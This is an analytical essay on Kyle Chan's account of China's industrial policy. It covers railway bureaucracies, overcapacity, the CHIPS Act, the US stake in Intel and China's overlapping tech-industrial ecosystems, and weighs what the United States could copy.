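# Kyle Chan on what the United States can learn from China's industrial policy

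## Government capacity and how Chan explains China's industrial success

Kyle Chan is an American sociologist who studies how China builds industries and infrastructure. His main subject is industrial policy, or government action to build up chosen industries or technologies through subsidies, finance, procurement, regulation or other means. China has practised it for decades and now leads the world in steel, shipbuilding, batteries and electric cars, among other things. Chan argues that the United States should borrow some Chinese methods, reject others, and put more effort into its own strengths than into slowing China down. The soundness of this advice depends first on whether he is right about China.

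Chan grew up in Los Angeles, the child of immigrants from Hong Kong, and studied economics at the University of Chicago. He told Kuo (2026), in *Kyle Chan on the Great Reversal in Global Technology Flows*, that he found the teaching rigorous but unsatisfying because economists treated coordination problems as small holes in a theory of markets, while in China and India they looked to him like "the story itself". After a few years in management consulting, he took a doctorate in sociology at Princeton, with two years of fieldwork on railways in both countries, and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. He was also an adjunct researcher at the RAND Corporation. He joined the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in October 2025, according to its *Meet new fellow Kyle Chan, China technology expert*.

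### State capacity, and what "High Capacity" means

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do. The newsletter Modern Power, whose author also wrote *Recoding America*, defines it in nearly the same words. The definition does not cover whether the decision was wise.

Chan distinguishes state capacity from authoritarian rule, though people often conflate the two. Living in India convinced him that the gap between India and China was not just a matter of democracy, and he now counts democracy among India's advantages because Western governments and companies want to deal with it. The size of a government is also a poor guide to its capacity. Small teams ran some of China's largest rail projects, and Batson (2025), in *Historical trajectories of local government in India and China*, focuses on where officials work rather than how many there are, noting that India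 has many more of its public servants at the state level.

Government capacity is also different from central planning. Under Mao, Five-Year Plans set hard output targets for a command economy. In *China's technology long game*, Chan describes today's plans as signals that local governments and private firms use to align their own efforts with national priorities. The 2006–2010 edition changed the Chinese word for "plan" to one that suggests guidance.

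Chan's newsletter is called *High Capacity*, which suggests a theory of high-capacity states. When The Wire China asked what he was trying to achieve with it, he said that public discussion oversimplified or distorted China's industrial policy, and he did not explain the title. The tagline, which Reletter's *High Capacity* reproduces, lists manufacturing, supply chains, AI, clean technology and trade. On the podcast Manifold, Chan said that industrial capacity is more than physical factories and includes the "organizational capacity that a society has", which he tied to talent and to a decently functioning government. His work can therefore be read as a claim that the capacity to organise produces the capacity to manufacture, and that countries competing over technology are partly competing over organisation. Chan does not define "high capacity" that way in either interview.

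### High-speed rail and the comparison with India

Chan's best evidence is about railways. In 1947 India had nearly 54,000 km of railway and China had about 27,000 km, of which civil war had left barely 8,000 km usable, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015). By 2015 China had about 110,000 km, while India had added only about 11,000 km. China opened its first high-speed line, from Beijing to Tianjin, in 2008. Its high-speed network now exceeds 30,000 miles (about 48,000 km), more than the rest of the world combined. India's first high-speed line, between Mumbai and Ahmedabad, was still under construction and behind schedule in 2023, according to the Taipei Times.

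China first acquired high-speed train technology from abroad. In his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025), Chan describes how the Ministry of Railways directly matched foreign manufacturers, such as Siemens and Alstom, with Chinese ones, such as Changchun Railway Vehicles and Qingdao Sifang. The foreign firms shared designs and manufacturing know-how in return for access to an enormous new market, a bargain that Chinese officials call market access for technology. The foreign firms withheld some technology, including parts of the signalling software. China also set up research laboratories to study high-speed rail design and then developed its own models. It later merged its train makers into one state company, CRRC, which became the foreign firms' main global rival.

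Besides buying and copying trains, China had to build thousands of kilometres of line, and Chan attributes its success at this to who could make decisions. China gave each project to a special company, often with a hundred people or fewer in charge of a line worth billions of dollars. The method came partly from Japanese project management. The managers lived with the project, had the power to settle trade-offs, such as whether to go over budget or miss the deadline, and took the blame if things went wrong. Chan calls this structure "nodal". He calls the structure of Indian Railways "diffuse", because functional departments cut across regional ones and each project came under several chains of command. Nobody felt able to take responsibility, and even mundane decisions went all the way to the top.

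Chan set out this argument in a 2022 article on railway bureaucracies, which he discusses in The Belt and Road Podcast's *Comparing the Railway Bureaucracies in China and India with Kyle Chan*. *State Capacity and Institutional Structure* (2019), an earlier conference paper that uses the same vocabulary, gives the general principle of "empowered accountability", which holds that officials perform best when their power to decide matches what they must answer for. On this account, the Chinese system is less top-down than the Indian one.

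China's and India's railways are fairly comparable. Both were state monopolies under a railway ministry, and as late as the 1990s they were roughly level in scale and sophistication. Development specialists who had worked in both countries told Chan that India's engineers were extremely talented, so neither ownership nor technical skill explains the gap. But the countries may differ in many other ways, and the 2019 paper says only that regime type and investment "fail to fully explain" the gap, so these could still explain much of it. Wang (2022) offers a rival account in *Executive Agency and State Capacity in Development*. Drawing on more than 180 interviews about Chinese-backed railways in Kenya and Ethiopia, Wang found that projects went well when a leader's political survival depended on them and that leader had the authority to assemble a coalition. Perhaps China's project companies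 could act because everyone knew the top leadership wanted the lines. Chan concedes that other parts of the Chinese bureaucracy are as diffuse as India's railways, so a stronger test would compare nodal and diffuse agencies within one country.

Wain-Williams puts the debts of China State Railway Group, the national operator, above ¥6 trillion (about $830 billion), with new lines planned for inland provinces where fewer people will ride them. Pekingnology's *China massively overbuilt high-speed rail, says leading economic geographer* reports that Lu Dadao made this argument in June 2025. Chan answers that critics who look for a profit on each line miss the purpose, which was to raise output across the whole economy. He admits that this is hard to measure and that some of the money was wasted. His reply is fair to critics who focus on profit but weaker against Lu, since benefits to the wider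 economy can justify a large network without justifying the last few thousand kilometres of it, and a government that is very good at building may still be mediocre at judging when to stop.

### From Beijing's signal to the price war

Railways differ from most Chinese industries because the state controlled the whole sector. Chan describes a looser process in solar panels and cars, with nobody running it from end to end.

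The central government starts the process by publishing a plan that sets targets and lists the technologies it wants, such as Made in China 2025, the manufacturing programme of 2015. Ministries, provinces and cities write their own plans in response, and most of the funding and practical work happens at the local level. Local governments find land, arrange loans, court foreign companies and support favoured local firms, each with a somewhat different strategy. They compete hard because the party judges officials against their peers as well as on absolute results, as RAND's *An Anatomy of Industrial Involution in China* (2025) explains. A new battery plant can help an official's case for promotion. Chan told Manie, in *Kyle Chan on China's industrial dynamics*, that this is one reason Chinese firms sometimes pursue volume before profit.

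When many places back the same industry, the number of firms grows. Chan finds managed competition even among state-owned companies. In a newsletter passage that Interfluidity quotes, he describes several competent state construction firms bidding for each contract, while their parent companies keep any one of them from becoming too weak or too dominant. In more open industries, competition should then eliminate the weak firms and leave a few that can succeed abroad. Policymakers watch what starts to work, increase their support for it, and change course when circumstances change.

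Solar power is Chan's example of that last step. In the 1990s Germany and other European countries began to subsidise solar power generously, and equipment makers in Germany, Japan and the United States started selling complete production lines with technical support. Chinese firms such as Yingli and Suntech, with help from their local governments, bought the equipment and exported to Europe. After the 2008 financial crisis European governments cut their support, and soon afterwards the United States and the European Union put tariffs on Chinese panels, so the industry lost its customers. The central government responded with a wave of state bank loans, particularly from China Development Bank, and with policies to create a huge solar market at home.

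Chan rightly takes this as proof of adaptability, since the state kept its goal but completely changed its method. But the state's response also helped weak firms survive. When demand collapsed, which would ordinarily close factories, the state lent more money and found new buyers. Pekingnology's *Lan Xiaohuan on China's Local Government Competition and Overcapacity* notes that solar is also the textbook case of overcapacity, meaning more factory capacity than buyers will support at prices that cover costs.

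Removing weak firms is the least reliable part of the sequence, and Chinese officials agree. In July 2025 the Communist Party's leading journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay blaming local interference and poor bankruptcy procedures for keeping "zombie firms" alive, according to Trivium China (2025). MERICS, a German research institute on China, lists intervention that prevents consolidation as a common policy cause of overcapacity. Chan recalls a time when local governments feared layoffs and unrest too much to let dying industries fail.

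He concedes most of the other drawbacks too. In The Wire China interview he spoke of "a tremendous amount of waste" and of "amateur hour" among local officials who know little about the industries they fund. His example was data centres that make no technical sense. Solar, battery, wind-turbine and electric-car makers often earn little or no profit, which leaves them little to spend on research. He also agreed that China's policy tools raise production without creating consumers to buy the output. Later evidence supports him. S&P Global reports that factory utilisation is falling and that investment in state-owned enterprises and strategic sectors often failed to bring strong productivity gains. DigiChina's *Forum* discusses a drive in China's newest Five-Year Plan to cut waste in computing infrastructure. *Xi doubles down on state-led growth* (Saich, 2026) finds that the plan largely sidelines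 the long-promised push to raise consumption.

Chan and the critics disagree about how unusual this is. He compares it to bubbles in market economies, where investors pile into companies with more promise than profit. The East is Read's *Huang Yiping* presents the Peking University economist's contrary view that some overinvestment accompanies any industrial take-off, but local governments in China amplify it. Huang's view seems more convincing. A bubble ends when investors run out of money or confidence, but Rhodium Group's *Overcapacity at the Gate* says Chinese firms can expand on low margins without the fear of bankruptcy that restrains firms elsewhere.

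### How much capacity explains

China's car industry is hard to explain with any theory that credits the state. From the 1950s Beijing backed state-run carmakers with Soviet help, but they built very few cars. From the 1980s it tried joint ventures with foreign firms, more than 70 of them by 2000. Production soared, but critics in China called the policy a failure because it enriched General Motors and Volkswagen without producing strong Chinese brands. In the late 1990s, companies such as Geely and Chery brought new life to the industry. Local governments backed them, though the central government regarded them as "unauthorized". China did not find the approach that eventually worked until 2007, when it began a campaign for electric vehicles under a science minister who had been an engineer at Audi.

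China has had less success with chips. It tried joint ventures, then hired engineers away from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and from 2014 invested heavily through state funds. Bankruptcies and major frauds followed, and the state planning agency complained of chaos. Chan calls the record both a success and a failure, because Chinese firms have caught up a great deal in older types of chip but remain far behind at the cutting edge.

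Chan attributes such histories to persistence. He says China had no master plan and "kept throwing resources at the issue" until some of its efforts succeeded. This is more believable than tales of Chinese foresight, but if every failure counts as an experiment still under way, no failure can count against the theory. It needs to explain when persistence works. Though Chan does not put it this way, the cases suggest that organisation helps most when the task is to build an existing technology quickly and at scale. High-speed rail already existed, its foreign owners were willing to share the technology, and the state was the only customer. In advanced chips, the leading technology keeps advancing, as Chan notes, and foreign governments restrict the sale of key machines.

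The car story also makes it harder to say what "capacity" means. If it means carrying out what the government decides, then Geely's and Chery's entry into the industry was a failure of capacity, since Beijing had decided who could make cars and could not, or did not, enforce the decision. Overcapacity is a similar case. Chan describes the central government as telling local officials to invest in priority industries while warning them not to overinvest. RAND judges that central crackdowns can suppress the excess for a while or push it into new industries, but never eliminate it, and the Lowy Institute similarly argues that central agencies have little oversight of local factories. So it is not obvious that the Chinese state that built the railways through small accountable teams is the same kind of state that produced the electric-car boom, which owes a good deal to local governments doing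 more than Beijing wanted.

Another objection, from American politics, is that talk of state capacity blames procedure (permits, reviews, lawsuits) for failures that owe more to private power and money. This applies more to the writer Dan Wang than to Chan, because Wang's book *Breakneck*, the subject of an interview in Statecraft, contrasts China's "engineering state" with America's "lawyerly society". But Chan's railway research is also about procedure, specifically who may approve what, and the ¥6 trillion of debt shows that China's project companies had money as well as clear lines of command.

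Chan's own evidence supports the critics on private power. He says that technology transfer worked where the Chinese government bargained aggressively, and that foreign companies resist such demands as hard as they can, sometimes with their home governments' support. Beijing could prevail because it controlled entry to a vast market. It also has a hold over its own companies that no democracy has. Chan notes that outspoken entrepreneurs such as Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, got "more than a slap on the wrist", and that others learned from this. State capacity is therefore harder to separate from authoritarian rule in industry than in the railway comparison. Any government could set up a project company with a clear chief and a clear budget, but making large private firms accept terms they dislike takes political strength that better organisation will not provide.

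## Public risk-taking, the CHIPS Act and the limits of copying China

One Chinese practice that Chan recommends to Americans is giving companies money, which takes much less political strength than dictating terms to them. In the Brookings interview, he adds that China learned some of these lessons from the United States.

His argument concerns the valley of death, the stage between a working prototype and a commercial product, where private money is often scarce. A company at that stage may have to pay for a factory before it has customers, and its backers may wait ten years for a return. The reasoning has four steps:

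1. Markets and private capital leave gaps, especially where the benefits to society are large but slow to arrive.
2. Public money can fill those gaps. In China, government investment funds, industrial parks and pilot programmes help companies get from prototype to sale.
3. A government that does this will back some failures, so it has to be able to tolerate them.
4. A public programme can make bold bets and still answer for how it spends the money.

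Few economists would dispute that the gaps exist, but the second step does not follow easily from that. An investor who turns a company down may be leaving a gap or may have noticed that the company is bad. Outsiders can't easily tell which, so a public fund that takes what private investors reject will end up with many bad companies. Chan's condition about benefits to society helps because it explains how a sound project could fail to pay its investors, but any applicant for a subsidy can claim to meet it. Chan says he believes the fourth step but does not describe the mechanism.

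### Solyndra, Tesla and the sums

Solyndra, a Californian maker of solar panels, received $535 million in federal money in 2009 and went bust in under two years (de La Bruyère and Picarsic, 2024, *How actually to compete with China*). Chan complains that Americans celebrate risk in private business but let this one case "haunt us for years". He says China takes a portfolio approach and tolerates some failure and waste for the sake of progress across a whole sector. The memory of Solyndra does seem to matter, since *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (Schneider, 2026) lists the fear of "another Solyndra" among the things holding American policy back.

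Tesla is the usual answer to critics who cite Solyndra. The Energy Department lent the carmaker $465 million in 2010, and Tesla repaid it in 2013, years early. Although Tesla became a giant, the two loans together were a poor portfolio for the Treasury, because the public bore the loss on Solyndra but received only repayment with interest from Tesla, whose shareholders kept the rest of the gains.

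If a lender earns 20% over the life of a good loan, after its own borrowing costs, and recovers nothing from a bad one, it needs five good loans to make up for each bad loan of the same size. Five borrowers in six must therefore succeed. (If the margin is *g*, the break-even success rate is 1/(1 + *g*).) At that margin, a loan the size of Tesla's would earn $93 million, and it would take six of them to cover the loss on Solyndra. Tesla's actual loan, repaid after about three years at a low rate, earned far less. An investor who holds shares needs far fewer successes. If the winners rise fivefold, one success in five is enough to break even.

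So "bold bets" make financial sense for a shareholder, but a government that only lends has to be about as careful as a bank. Chan's argument works only if the public gets a share in the winners or the benefits to society are large enough to count as part of the return. He relies on the benefits. That is reasonable, since governments don't expect a profit from most roads either, but it makes the return much harder to measure, because someone has to estimate what Tesla would have done without the loan and how much of the later progress in electric cars to credit to the loan. The same difficulty came up with the wider benefits of Chinese high-speed rail.

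A portfolio also reduces risk only if its bets would fail for different reasons. The American Conservative argues that a company like Solyndra had no way to compete with Chinese production. It also notes that Yingli, one of the Chinese solar firms that had exported to Europe, paid $7.5 million in 2016 to settle an antitrust suit by Solyndra. De La Bruyère and Picarsic concluded in The Spectator that control over value chains and markets decides who wins, and that Washington is set to repeat Solyndra's failure with more money in more sectors. If they are right, backing ten American solar start-ups would not have spread the risk, because all ten would have been likely to fail for the same reason.

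Chan's testimony to the U.S.-China commission supports this reading, because it describes how cycles of Chinese overinvestment cause swings in world prices and volumes that make it hard for private foreign firms to keep going. A company in such an industry needs buyers who will pay its prices as well as a loan to build its factory. Beijing supplied buyers when its solar firms lost their export markets, whereas Washington helped Solyndra only with its factory.

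### The CHIPS Act of 2022

The CHIPS and Science Act is a much bigger test of public risk-taking, though its aims go beyond Chan's argument. Bown and Wang (2024) explain that governments also worry about supply disruptions, rivals that could exploit trade dependence, and the use of chips in weapons and surveillance.

The Act provided $52 billion for the chip industry. Of this, $39 billion went into a grant programme, according to ChinaTalk's *The CHIPS Act and National Security*. The Act also created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip plants, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. Officials negotiated the grants company by company, whereas any plant that qualifies gets the credit, so officials don't have to choose which companies to support.

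To receive the grants, companies had to accept "guardrails" that limited their expansion in China. ChinaTalk's *China CHIPS Act Guardrails* praises their design because chipmakers usually lobby hard against such limits. The government also paid the grants in instalments, as companies reached agreed milestones.

The sum was small by industry standards. Noahpinion's *Industrial policy starts with semiconductors* put the cost of one top-of-the-line factory at $10–20 billion, so the money would have built two to four. The Act could only work by attracting private money, and it has attracted a great deal. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC committed $65 billion to its site in Arizona and then, in March 2025, another $100 billion. Its first factory there began volume production in late 2024, and a new Intel factory in the same state followed in 2025. In early 2026, Schneider called it the biggest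 chip-building boom in memory, with a decent share of the new capacity in the United States. AEI's *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy*, from a think tank that generally favours free markets, says that the country has gone from being unable to make high-end chips to potentially leading the world. That is generous, since TSMC still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan, and in early 2025 Intel delayed the opening of its first Ohio factory until 2030 or later.

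It is hard to say how much of this the Act caused. Mike Schmidt, who ran the office that awarded the grants, calls it a critical catalyst for TSMC's investment and argues that tariffs alone would not have revived American chipmaking. He is not a neutral judge, and demand for AI chips would have led companies to build new factories somewhere even without the Act. The Act probably affected where companies built more than whether they built. That is a success for national security, because the goal was to get factories built in the United States. But it offers little evidence about the valley of death, because TSMC and Intel were established manufacturers with products to sell.

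Chan's comments on the CHIPS Act are brief. He discusses it most fully in *Third Plenum Industrial Policy*, a 2024 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, where he credits the Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, a clean-energy law also passed in 2022, with "sizable progress". He feared that a new administration would abandon both. China has backed industries such as electric vehicles and batteries for years or decades, while American policy may swing sharply, a difference he calls the "persistence gap". Companies that expect a reversal will value a promised subsidy at less than its face value, which he calls a "policy discount factor", and will therefore invest less. In a May 2025 New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Tariff Walls*, he accused President Trump of wanting to roll back the chip programmes. He does not discuss the design of the grants in either essay.

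He was half right, since in 2025 Congress cut back the clean-energy subsidies but made the chip tax credit more generous. The gap between the two countries may also be narrower than he suggests. The Hoover Institution's *Industrial Policy Uncertainty in China* (2023) presents work by Andrew Sinclair, who collected every industrial policy announcement by China's State Council from 2008 to 2022. Sinclair found that investors heavily discount promises of future support in China too, because Beijing may abandon its policies. The American discount could still be larger, but Chan would need a measurement to show it. Persistence will also cost money. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) warned that Congress would probably have to pay again to keep leading-edge production in the United States.

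### Washington becomes a shareholder

In August 2025 the Trump administration released $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, most of them under the CHIPS Act, and took about 10% of Intel's shares in return. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the government received 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, and that they were worth about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November.

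The Intel stake gives the public a share in a winner, which the Tesla loan did not. Even after the stock's fall, the paper gain of about $15.5 billion would cover 29 losses the size of Solyndra. But CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* counted $10 billion in federal money committed in exchange for such stakes, most of it for Intel. A single stock is a poor basis for a general policy when it can lose 60% of its value in five months.

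The deal also weakened accountability, which Chan wants to keep strong. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* criticizes the administration for giving up the milestones attached to the old grants and agreeing, with a few exceptions, to vote its shares for whatever Intel's management proposes. Citing court documents from a shareholder lawsuit, Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, reports that a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel not to mistake the offer for a negotiation and advised it to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms for shareholders, including the immediate release of the grants. That release was a loss for taxpayers, because the government could no longer withhold the money until Intel delivered. A judge is due to hear the case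 on 10 December 2026.

China tried something similar to this silent partnership, although LPE Project calls the arrangement distinctly American. China's national chip fund put up 49% of the initial capital of YMTC, a maker of memory chips, against 13% from YMTC's parent company, Unigroup. The fund still did not control YMTC, according to the Taipei Times (2022), on the theory that bureaucrats should not run companies. State backing helped Unigroup borrow, but it borrowed too much and defaulted. YMTC survived, and Chan told the commission that it nearly won a contract to supply Apple before the US government stepped in. IGCC's *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China’s Semiconductor Industrial Policy* reports that policies which once looked wasteful are being reconsidered as CXMT, a memory-chip maker in Hefei, and other local champions catch up. This is decent evidence for the portfolio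 view, although it does not show that China had to waste so much to get there.

YMTC is also relevant to separate advice in Chan's testimony. In industries where American firms still lead or compete, including semiconductor manufacturing, he wants the government to keep them from failing in market downturns, because competitiveness is much harder to restore than to maintain. This argument does not depend on the valley of death, and it is hard to reconcile with the portfolio argument, since a portfolio manager lets losing investments fail.

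In March 2024 Intel announced up to $8.5 billion in federal support, and by August it was announcing missed earnings and widespread layoffs. American Compass' *Chipping Away* ridicules the critics who took this as proof that the Act had failed. Chan gives no rule for deciding whether Intel was a failed bet that Washington should have accepted or a capability that it had to save. The Unigroup affair suggests keeping the engineers, factories and suppliers while letting the owners lose their money. The Act came fairly close to this by paying TSMC and Samsung as well as Intel, so that American chipmaking did not depend on one company. The government's stake in Intel goes against this approach. Gary Hufbauer, a trade economist, told Quartz that a state which has put money into a company tends to give it more support.

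### What can be copied

Chan does not propose copying the Chinese system, and he mentions its limits as a model at various points. Gerard DiPippo, Francesca Ghiretti and Benjamin Lenain write more bluntly in RAND's *Beyond Tariffs* (2025) that countries without China's governing structures cannot replicate the way its party-state steers industry and finance. The table combines their views with Chan's and marks the limits that are inferences from the evidence.

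| Chinese practice | For the United States | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Public money for technologies that are not yet commercial | Copy | Chan |
| Tolerating single failures within a portfolio | Copy, with strong accountability | Chan |
| Support that lasts for years | Copy | Chan; RAND agrees |
| Market access for technology | Copy where American firms lag | Chan |
| Protection at home without success abroad | Avoid | Chan |
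| Waste on the Chinese scale | Avoid | Inferred from Chan's criticisms |
| Local governments competing with state finance | Mostly impossible | Inferred |
| Party control of industry and finance | Impossible | RAND |

American states compete for factories, mainly with tax breaks. But nearly all of them must balance their budgets, and only North Dakota has long run a bank of its own, so they cannot direct as much credit to an industry as Chinese cities do. They also answer to residents. *Chips in the Desert* (Bue, 2026) describes Arizona officials weighing local worries about rising costs and environmental damage against the demands of national policymakers, businesses and voters. States also mostly compete over where a company will put a plant it already plans to build. This produces fewer industrial experiments than competition among Chinese cities, and less overcapacity.

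Chan asks Americans to tolerate "some degree" of failure, but he harshly criticizes the amount of waste in China. He does not say how much is too much. A democracy can probably tolerate less than China can, because an opposition party can campaign on every failure.

Chan warns most forcefully against relying on tariffs. In the New York Times essay he calls them short-term "Band-Aids" and predicts that companies sheltered behind them will sell middling, expensive goods, almost entirely to Americans. The Chinese record supports him. DiPippo and his co-authors show that customs duties came to 0.18% of China's GDP in 2024, against 0.27% in the United States, even before the tariff increases of 2025. Tariffs also do not make companies compete abroad. According to CSIS's *Wins and Losses*, successful East Asian governments made the firms they supported compete in markets those governments did not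 protect, so a company could not survive on political favour alone. DiPippo and his co-authors note that the United States is too large and too rich to grow through exports as China did in the 2000s. It could still make foreign sales a condition of support.

### The case against industrial policy

Critics say that governments choose projects badly, and the arithmetic above supports their case. Officials see mostly the projects that private investors turned down, know less about them than the applicants do, and risk other people's money. The best available response is to make companies risk their own money first. Under the Act, companies paid most of the cost of their plants, which screens out projects they do not believe in. But the firms most willing to invest are also the most likely to have built anyway, so a requirement that protects taxpayers from failed projects also makes them more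 likely to subsidize plants that did not need the money.

Subsidies also invite lobbying. Lin and Zhu argue that politicians have strong incentives to use industrial policy to win votes or reward allies. Defenders of subsidies usually propose fixed conditions and end dates as a safeguard. The Intel deal has badly weakened their case, because one administration wrote the conditions and the next traded them away in a few weeks. Tax credits with published rules are less vulnerable because they give officials less to bargain over, but the credits cannot be aimed at a particular company in the valley of death.

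CSIS's *China Is the Wrong Industrial Policy Model for the United States* argues that Chinese policy has slowed growth by working against the country's comparative advantage and has soured relations with trading partners. CSIS defends the CHIPS Act as different because the Act spends modest sums over five years, targets a narrow list of technologies, and leaves most investment decisions to private finance. That defence fits the Act as Congress passed it, but AEI's *Where Are the CHIPS Going to Fall* (2025) objects that the Intel stake abandoned the original rationale of encouraging private investment while preserving competition.

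Chan has another reply, which holds even if China's policy is inefficient. In The Wire China's *Kyle Chan on What We Need to Know About China’s Industrial Policy* (2025), he argues that American companies that might have done well in an ordinary market now face rivals with enormous state backing, so a country that relies on the market alone may lose industries it would otherwise have kept. AEI's essay on the Act partly concedes the point, arguing that industrial policy is still weak in general but that China's willingness to disrupt supply chains makes it worth paying something to reduce the risk. This argument is strong for chips, where a state-backed rival exists and losing the industry would endanger national security. It is much weaker for a federal fund that backs young technology companies in general. Such a fund would still have to show that it can tell the next Tesla from the next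 Solyndra, or own enough of the winners that it does not need to.

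## Manufacturing scale and learning from Chinese companies

A company's prospects depend heavily on the industries around it, which is one reason why single bets like Solyndra and Tesla are so hard to judge. Chan examined this dependence in *China's overlapping tech-industrial ecosystems* (2025), an essay for his newsletter. The title is his name for industries that share suppliers, firms and technologies, so that progress in one helps the others. He lists four ways it can help:

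- A new industry can buy parts from suppliers who are already in the country, and work with them to adapt the parts.
- Established industries give a new supplier its first customers. If they would rather buy abroad, the government can push them with tariffs or local-content rules.
- Know-how carries over. A company that can make inverters, which convert one type of electric current into another, can serve solar plants, electric cars, railways and telecoms.
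- A part that several industries buy sells in larger numbers, so its makers can produce it more cheaply.

Only the last of these is an economy of scale, and it is unusual because a carmaker's costs can fall when other companies make more phones, even if it makes no more cars itself. Suppose the cost of a battery falls by 20% each time total output doubles, and phones are initially the only use for batteries. If cars, drones and grid storage then each add as much demand as phones, output quadruples and the cost falls by 36%, including for phone makers that sell no more phones than before.

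Trade weakens this part of the argument, because a Korean battery maker can reach the same volume by selling to phone and car companies in ten countries. The case for having all the industries in one country depends mostly on the other mechanisms, which work better when companies are near each other. For example, former Huawei engineers founded Inovance, which made some of the early motors for Chinese electric cars.

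### Electric cars and their neighbours

Chan's main example is the electric car. CATL and BYD, China's two giant battery makers, drew on the country's experience making lithium batteries for phones and computers. The phone industry also supplied touchscreens and control electronics. China's conventional car industry, the world's largest since the late 2000s, already had suppliers of brakes, seats and air conditioning, and long experience with factory robots. Hesai and Robosense provided lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

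Progress then spread from cars to other industries. Carmakers' demand for batteries gave battery makers more volume and experience, a two-way process that Chan calls "industrial coevolution". Better batteries and sensors also helped drones and robotaxis, he told Brookings. Robot makers could draw on a large network of suppliers of motors, sensors and gearboxes. Companies also entered new industries, with Xiaomi going from phones to cars, the drone maker DJI into lidar, and the carmaker Li Auto into humanoid robots.

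Chan does not say what would count against the idea, and he needs to, because almost any two industries share something. One test is whether countries that are strong in neighbouring industries go on to succeed in the new one, and Japan looks like a counterexample. Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, Japanese firms led in cars, cameras and factory robots, and Nissan launched the electric Leaf in 2010. Japan had nearly everything it needed and still fell far behind China in electric cars, partly because Toyota preferred hybrids. Overlap seems to make an industry cheaper to build once somebody has decided to build it, as Beijing did with electric cars in 2007.

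Chips are a second difficulty. China's electronics factories buy enormous numbers of them, and Chan notes that knowledge of polysilicon helps with both solar cells and chips. Yet when he testified in 2025, foreign companies supplied more than 90% of the chips in Chinese cars. The industry ministry was then pressing carmakers to switch to Chinese chips, and Chan accepts that helping a weak industry this way can hurt the industries connected to it.

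The outside evidence supports Chan's argument, but there is little of it. The U.S.-China commission concluded in *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) that advances in overlapping industries had spurred innovation in others, but Chan had testified to the commission that year, so its conclusion is not fully independent of his work. Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein (2026) reviewed Chinese-language sources in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* and found that policy concentrates on technological links between industries. This is evidence of what officials intend, not of what they achieve. Companies' decisions may be better evidence. *Can the West recover from China's hi-tech knockout blow?* (Chatham House, 2025) reports that the mining company Fortescue dropped plans to make motors for electric trucks in Britain and will make them in China, where costs are lower and delivery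 is faster.

Shih (2025), in *Will tariffs drive domestic innovation?*, also offers a simpler explanation, attributing much of CATL's and BYD's lead to the size of their home market, which gave them economies of scale and helped them learn to cut production costs. Some cases, such as the carmaker Nio, fit both explanations. Nio has cut the price of its ES8 by about 20% since 2018, and in the Financial Times' *China shock 2.0* its chief executive mentions using less aluminium, making chips in-house and no longer importing the air suspension from Germany. Chan is probably right that the overlap exists, but none of this evidence separates its effect from that of having the world's largest car market.

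### Competition in two phases

In his testimony, Chan says this industrial strength affects foreign companies in two phases. First, Chinese firms replace foreign ones in China. Inovance, Siasun and other Chinese robot makers have taken more than half of the domestic market from incumbents such as Fanuc and ABB, and BYD and Geely are displacing General Motors, Volkswagen and Toyota. The foreign companies face stronger rivals and lose one of their largest and fastest-growing markets.

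The winners then compete abroad, where conditions are harder. They lose the political support they had at home, many buyers associate Chinese goods with low quality, and foreign governments want to protect jobs and worry about security.

Carmakers are overcoming these obstacles quickly. Chinese exports rose from fewer than 1 million passenger vehicles in 2020 to more than 7 million in 2025, according to figures from the consultancy Automobility cited in *The European cars made in China*. Exports in the first four months of 2026 were 61% higher than a year earlier. Those totals include foreign brands, such as Teslas made in Shanghai, so market share is a better measure of Chinese companies' success. Chinese brands took 14.6% of the European market in September 2026, according to Stumpf in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*. Some of this expansion may reflect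 weakness at home, where a price war gives companies a strong reason to sell abroad.

Chan went further in his May 2025 New York Times essay, suggesting that historians may date the start of a "Chinese century" to the first months of Trump's second term. If both countries kept to their current paths, he wrote, China would dominate high-end manufacturing, from cars and chips to commercial jets, and the contest for AI supremacy would be between Chinese cities. The headline, "In the Future, China Will Be Dominant. The U.S. Will Be Irrelevant," omitted that condition. Kaiser Kuo, host of the podcast Sinica, thought Chan probably had not chosen the headline and might not even have approved it.

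Kuo agreed with Chan's criticism of American policy on tariffs, immigration and research. But he distrusted the idea of a Chinese century and warned against treating China's rise as inevitable or America's decline as permanent. Chan assumes that America can change course if it chooses to. Kuo was more pessimistic about this, and thinks that a country used to leading may be unable to recognise an equal. Chan replied that he agreed with this deeper analysis and wished he could have included many of Kuo's points.

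The forecast about AI has held up poorly. The Financial Times' *The China-US tech truce is fragile* puts the revenue of American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at 100 times that of China's leading AI start-ups. The forecast about manufacturing has held up better, although Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* describes Chinese leaders as keenly aware that they still depend on foreign high-tech inputs. Chan has since discussed with the newsletter AI Proem how today's stories about both countries could turn out to be wrong. Current trends are also a weak basis for forecasts because one of the two governments changes its industrial policy every few years.

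### Reversing the bargain

China's car industry learned a great deal from the foreign companies it now threatens. China traded access to its market for technology, as it did with high-speed trains. It made foreign carmakers form joint ventures with state-owned firms, beginning with American Motors and Beijing Auto in 1984. By 2000 there were also more than 500 joint ventures in car parts. General Motors' chief executive said in 2007 that the company's bet on China had "paid off for us very well", but Chan calls such deals a "Faustian bargain", in which foreign companies earned profits for a while and trained their future competitors.

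The carmaking ventures failed to produce strong Chinese brands, but the parts ventures may have mattered more. One parts venture, which Bosch helped form in Shanghai in the 1990s, became an important supplier of motors and control units for Chinese electric cars.

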